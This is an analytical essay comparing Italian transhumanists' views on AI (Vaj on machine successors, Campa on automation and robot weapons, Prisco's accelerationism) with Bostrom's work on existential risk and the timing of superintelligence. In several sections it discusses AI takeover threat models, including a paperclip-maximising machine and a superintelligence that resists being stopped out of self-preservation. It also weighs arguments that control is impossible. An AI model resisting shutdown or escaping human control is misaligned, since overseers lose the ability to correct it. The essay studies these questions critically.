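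Vaj's argument about replacement starts from biology. Genes incline animals to look after their offspring and close relatives, but not their species, whose members are mostly competitors in Darwinian terms. People do feel empathy for strangers, but they also feel it for animals and imaginary characters, so it depends more on how easily we identify with something than on how closely we are related to it. Vaj concludes that nothing in our nature justifies a basic loyalty to humans against everyone else.

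He adds that people have always understood descent loosely. A nation may feel continuous with ancestors whose genes have almost disappeared from it, and such ties are often stronger than literal kinship. On this view, only prejudice would stop us from regarding human-like AIs as our children, like Moravec's "mind children", and as our legitimate successors. Vaj's literary model is Gazurmah, the artificial son whom the hero builds in Marinetti's Futurist novel *Mafarka*. He thinks the human species as we know it is much more certain to end through its own gradual transformation than through the sudden arrival of hostile machines.

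This criticism applies less to Bostrom than it may seem. His definition of existential risk does not require *Homo sapiens* to last forever, and both men can accept successors to our species. They differ over what would make a succession go well. Bostrom wants the future to contain something of value by a standard meant to hold for everyone, whereas Vaj lets particular people and communities decide whom they recognise as heirs.

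The paperclip machine fails by either standard. Nobody would see it as a child, and Vaj's case for adoption covers only AIs with recognisably human-like minds. His point about mixed groups offers no protection either, because the machine would harm every group at once by using up what they all need, without waging war on any of them. Someone who cares only about his family or his people therefore has as much reason to fear it as someone who cares about all of humanity.

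Vaj's question matters more when the harm is uneven. A drone threatens the people beneath it but protects the people who sent it, so calling it a danger to humanity would be misleading. The question also matters if machines displace people slowly and with their consent, for instance because many people come to prefer artificial heirs. Vaj would not call that a catastrophe, while Bostrom would first want to know whether the heirs had lives worth living.

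## Did they want AI development slowed or accelerated?

The AIT wanted more technology and fewer legal obstacles to research, but its manifesto does not say how fast AI should be developed. Campa later opposed bans on AI and robot weapons, and argued for rules about who profits from them and how armies use them. Prisco, speaking for himself while president of the association, has said he wants superintelligence as soon as possible.

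### The manifesto's technology policy

In the manifesto, Campa called promoting science and technology the primary aim of transhumanism. His policy had three stages: freedom, development and access. He put freedom of research first because a country wastes its research money if its laws forbid the work. He said the state should then support research that improves people's lives, starting with health and longevity. He thought Italy was fairly advanced in robotics but spent too little on biotechnology, and he asked for no extra money for AI.

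Access matters to him because he regards science as a collective product. He argues that a Japanese company could not have conceived of an atomic computer without the ideas of Democritus, Galileo and Leibniz, and that taxpayers often fund the research. He thinks inventors deserve a reward, but not an unconditional monopoly.

Campa trusts private firms as long as they offer good services in robotics, AI and nanotechnology widely and at competitive prices. In that case, he thinks the state and citizens need only keep watch. If "storture, iniquità, pericoli" (distortions, inequities, dangers) appear, he says transhumanists will support direct state intervention, even against multinational companies. If trust in private firms fails, he thinks it will be necessary to consider socialising the key industries, which he lists as biotechnology, robotics and nanotechnology. He doesn't explain why AI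 is missing from this list, and may have counted it as part of robotics.

The word "dangers" could cover a machine that escapes human control, but the proposed remedy is public ownership. A government that took over an AI company would still have to control the machine. Public ownership might help indirectly, since a state without competitors could develop AI slowly, but Campa does not suggest this. He proposes no safety tests, no limits on machines' capabilities and no plan for a machine more intelligent than its owners, which is unsurprising given his decision to keep the singularity out of present policy.

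Campa's enthusiasm for openness would make such control harder. He supports the freest possible spread of knowledge and suggests that citizens could step in where firms fail, as they do with open-source software. That makes sense for medicine, but Bostrom warned in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks* that once many people share a technology, it becomes extremely hard to stop it from spreading further.

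### Campa on automation

*Technological Growth and Unemployment* (Campa 2014) also presents exclusion from the benefits of technology as the main danger. Economists disagree about whether machines cause lasting unemployment, and Campa (2017) later stressed that reputable scholars stand on both sides. In the 2014 article, he assumes for the sake of argument that machines do cause it, and describes four possible futures.

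| Scenario | How it comes about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned end of work | Technology grows and the market distributes the wealth | A few owners prosper and most people live much like serfs |
| Planned end of robots | A government bans AI | Economic decline, smuggling and repression |
| Unplanned end of robots | Austerity, or taxes that robot industries cannot bear | Deindustrialisation |
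| Planned end of work | Citizens receive an income or own shares in robot industries | Machines do the hard work and people retire early |

In the first scenario, which comes from the robotics engineer Moravec, robots do almost all the work and few people earn wages. In the extreme case, the robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. Campa prefers the planned end of work. Each citizen might receive shares in the robot industries at birth, or the state might tax those industries and pay everyone a wage.

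He thinks people would still have to supervise the machines, partly to catch unforeseen side effects, and suggests that every citizen might do a few hours of this a week as compulsory service. That is a form of human control, but he designed it for machines that people can still supervise. Moravec also predicted that robots would design ever more intelligent successors. Campa calls this bold but not impossible, and leaves it for curious readers to pursue.

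Campa argues against a ban on AI. If one country banned it unilaterally, that country would lose to foreign competitors, so unemployment would probably rise. If the country closed its borders to protect its industries, it would face smuggling at home and stronger armies abroad. Campa calls a global ban the most "science-fictive" idea of all. He argues that it would fail if even a few countries refused to join, and that no power could enforce it for long, because a country that gives up the most powerful technologies cannot keep dominating the others.

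This is a good argument against banning all AI to save jobs. It is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, which would let a country keep its factory robots and most of its competitiveness. The strongest states could also enforce a narrow ban without giving up their existing weapons, though Campa's point about countries that refuse to join still applies to a narrow ban.

### Campa on military robots

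In *De Bello Robotico. An Ethical Assessment of Military Robotics*, Campa (2019) examines the weapons he had earlier named among the greatest hazards. He warns that terrorists could copy the robots, the machines could mistake civilians for soldiers, nobody might be clearly responsible for the deaths, and governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their soldiers were at risk.

He also shows that people with a veto over a machine may not use it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. By Campa's account, the ship's computer had identified the plane as a fighter, and none of the eighteen people in the command crew was willing to contradict the computer.

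Even so, Campa thinks a moratorium is unworkable, and uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why. Police hold two accomplices separately and offer each the same deal. If both stay silent, each serves six months. If only one betrays the other, the betrayer goes free and the silent one serves ten years. If each betrays the other, both serve five years. Whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by betraying, so both betray and serve five years instead of six months. Countries that cannot trust one another build robot weapons for the same reason, even if all would be safer without them.

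Campa therefore recommends a treaty on the use of the weapons rather than their possession. His precedent is nerve gas, which no army used on the battlefields of the Second World War, although Japan did use other poison gases in China. He also wants people to be able to stop a robot at any time. He says it seems more important to develop protection against tiny assassination drones than to put them on the market.

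A treaty on use works for a weapon that is harmless until someone fires it. But if Bostrom is right about self-preservation, a superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as it was running, and people might be unable to stop it.

Campa does discuss a revolt of the machines here, and gives six reasons why a war between humans and machines is unlikely this century. Science may not be able to reproduce consciousness, and even if it can, we are far from understanding it. A conscious machine need not be hostile. People would still have missiles and nuclear weapons, and would enhance themselves. Humans and machines would also merge, so they would not form two opposing sides. The first two reasons do not apply to Bostrom's scenario, in which the paperclip machine needs a goal and great skill at planning but no consciousness. The others are stronger, though superior weapons are useful only if people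 notice the danger in time.

### Prisco's accelerationism

The manifesto warned that people who flee from technology leave power to others. Prisco (2024) uses this warning to argue for faster AI development in *Q/A on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and effective accelerationism (e/acc)*. Effective accelerationism is a movement, begun in 2022, that advocates developing AI as fast as possible. One of its two pseudonymous founders, "Beff Jezos", is Guillaume Verdon, a quantum computing researcher who later started an AI hardware company. Prisco sees e/acc as an updated form of extropianism and a relative of Italian Futurism.

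He sums up its message as a call to advance in an "adventurous, unbridled, aggressive, arrogant, and even reckless way" to AGI and then superintelligence, because this reflects the will of the universe. He adds, "I agree so far."

The appeal to the universe rests on thermodynamics. Disorder in a closed system tends to increase until nothing much happens. According to the physicist Jeremy England and others, pockets of order such as living things speed this up by using energy and discharging waste. Prisco compares the universe to a room that becomes untidy slowly by itself and much faster with a teenager in it. He concludes that we follow the universe's will by building highly ordered systems and spreading them through space. But even if physics favours such systems, it does not follow that we should build them, just as we have no duty to start forest fires because they increase disorder quickly.

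Prisco disagrees with e/acc about the English philosopher Nick Land, who inspired some of it. In Land's philosophy, technology and capitalism drive history without regard for human suffering. Prisco replies that people are part of the universe too, so it cannot be wholly indifferent to them. He would like e/acc "with a human face", but only "as far as possible", because he puts our cosmic destiny and duty before other things. He would apparently choose speed over human welfare if the two conflicted.

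He does not take the fear of AI seriously. He says politicians and the media want to frighten people in order to control them and take more of their money. This accusation about motives does not answer any argument that AI is dangerous. When the interviewer asks about inequality, he replies that consumer technologies such as mobile phones start out as luxuries, but companies then find they can make more money by selling them to everyone. The manifesto he contributed to was less optimistic, and called for state intervention wherever the market failed to make technologies available to everyone.

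Prisco agrees with the British scientist James Lovelock's prediction that digital life will at first cooperate with people and then leave them behind. But Prisco hopes that our "mind children" will take us with them. He thinks future AIs will probably contain parts copied from human minds, so that people and machines will conquer the universe as one species.

### Does the impossibility of control favour speed?

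Prisco says it is ridiculous to think we could control superintelligences in the long term, since we cannot even control children who are only a little quicker than we are. If anything, he says, the superintelligences will control us. If he is right, what happens to us depends on their goals, so we have a reason to hurry only if they are likely to treat us well, or if we should build them regardless of how they treat us.

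Prisco expects "machines of loving grace" and regards creating a superior species as humanity's cosmic role. To someone who doesn't share these beliefs, the impossibility of controlling superintelligence is a reason not to build it, or at least to wait until we can predict its goals.

His comparison with children also supports patience. Parents do not control their grown children, but they spend years raising them, and the children inherit human feelings. Prisco similarly hopes that the machines will take us along because they will contain parts of human minds. If he is right, it would be sensible to develop mind uploading first, since racing ahead with every kind of AI could produce a superintelligence with nothing human in it.

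Prisco calls proposals to stop AI dangerous because they would leave the technology to countries such as China and to terrorist groups. This argument works for AI that people can still control, including AI weapons, but not for the uncontrollable machines he expects later. It matters who has a technology if the owner can direct it, but if nobody can control a superintelligence, neither the Chinese nor the American government could direct one built in its own country.

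Prisco also assumes that the West would stop alone. If China and the United States stopped together, neither would leave the technology to the other, though either could cheat on the agreement. Prisco is right about a one-sided halt but has not shown that a joint one is impossible. Terrorists are a poor reason to go faster, since they are much more likely to steal or misuse an advanced system than to build one.

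### Bostrom on the order and timing of development

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom accepted that nobody could completely enforce a ban on a technology with large commercial potential. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons. Campa's remark about drones follows the same principle, but the manifesto contains no such order of priorities.

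Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. He thought we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other risks, such as those from nanotechnology. He was more cautious in his 2014 book.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether and when to have risky surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, so many would die during a delay. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this average to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

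That figure depends on assuming a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but the real choice may be how long to wait.

In Bostrom's fuller models, waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk. If they reduce it very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if they make almost no progress, a long wait gains little. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the system to study, so he often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause resembles Campa's idea of owning a weapon without using it. It works only if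 people can contain the system while they study it.

The calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and Bostrom notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if those generations count. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. A reply in a discussion of the paper on the website LessWrong, apparently also by Bostrom, adds that he would not endorse the paper's perspective all things considered.

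He makes no policy recommendation but lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as secret programmes or work moving to less scrupulous countries. Critics still see the paper as a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls it an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

Prisco welcomed the paper for his own reasons. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) is evidently by him, since it calls *Tales of the Turing Church* "my book". He had previously wanted full speed "without any ifs or buts" and now supports acceleration "with only a very tiny bit of caution". He thinks many accelerationists are in a hurry because they are atheists who fear dying before superintelligence can save them. Prisco, who hopes for life after death, says he does not share their fear. He sees creating superintelligence as a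 cosmic duty.

This gives him less reason to hurry than Bostrom's patient has. If technology will one day raise the dead, people who die during a delay could still live again, but a badly made superintelligence might prevent anyone from ever raising them. A delay of a few decades also wouldn't stop anyone from fulfilling a duty to the cosmos.

### The dispute among transhumanists

In January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians mailing list, where much of modern transhumanism began, debated the same choice online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Max More, the founder of the Extropy Institute, stressed the danger of not using AGI, because ageing would otherwise kill everyone now alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once promoted superintelligence, answered that nobody understands today's AI systems and that a superintelligence built in the same way would kill everyone. He wants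 a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it.

More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More took the other side of the debate. Participants who disagreed with Yudkowsky favoured several imperfect layers of protection over his demand for near-perfect safety, and proposed defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases. Some hoped that people could keep up by enhancing their own brains. These ideas are close to Bostrom's differential development and place more emphasis on safety than Prisco does.

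The Mindplex report, probably also by Prisco, puts its author "firmly and unapologetically in the hardline pro-AI camp". It argues that people are black boxes too, and quotes Vita-More's remark that the four debaters are good people who have known each other for decades and are still not aligned. But people can live with such disagreements partly because none of them is vastly more powerful than the rest, whereas Prisco expects superintelligences to be millions of times more intelligent than we are.

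Prisco and Yudkowsky both doubt that anyone can control a superintelligence built in the near future, but they draw opposite conclusions. Campa agrees with neither. He would reject Yudkowsky's treaty as unworkable, but he does not treat speed as a duty, and his main concern is that ordinary people share in the gains. Vaj's hostility to the precautionary principle puts him closer to Prisco, though he argued about the fear of machines rather than the pace of research.

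### The call for prohibition in Italy

Some prominent Italians want to halt the development of superintelligence. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific agreement that people can develop superintelligence reliably and keep it under control. The institute warned of economic displacement, lost freedoms and possibly human extinction. L'Indipendente's *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la Superintelligenza Artificiale* reports more than 800 signatories, including Father Paolo Benanti, who chaired Italy's commission on algorithms, and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who played a key part in drafting the EU's AI Act.

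The proposed ban is much narrower than the global ban Campa rejected in 2014, because it leaves ordinary AI and robots alone. It would end once a condition is met, but that will never happen if Prisco is right that nobody can control a superintelligence. Countries that refused to join would be as much of a problem for this ban as for the global one.

Walter Ferri, the journalist who wrote the L'Indipendente article, criticised the call on different grounds. He thought superintelligence was extremely remote and feared that the campaign would distract people from the harm AI was already doing. Campa had made a similar complaint in 2008 about basing policy on the singularity. The claim that superintelligence is extremely remote is now much harder to defend, because AI systems have improved so fast since Ferri wrote.
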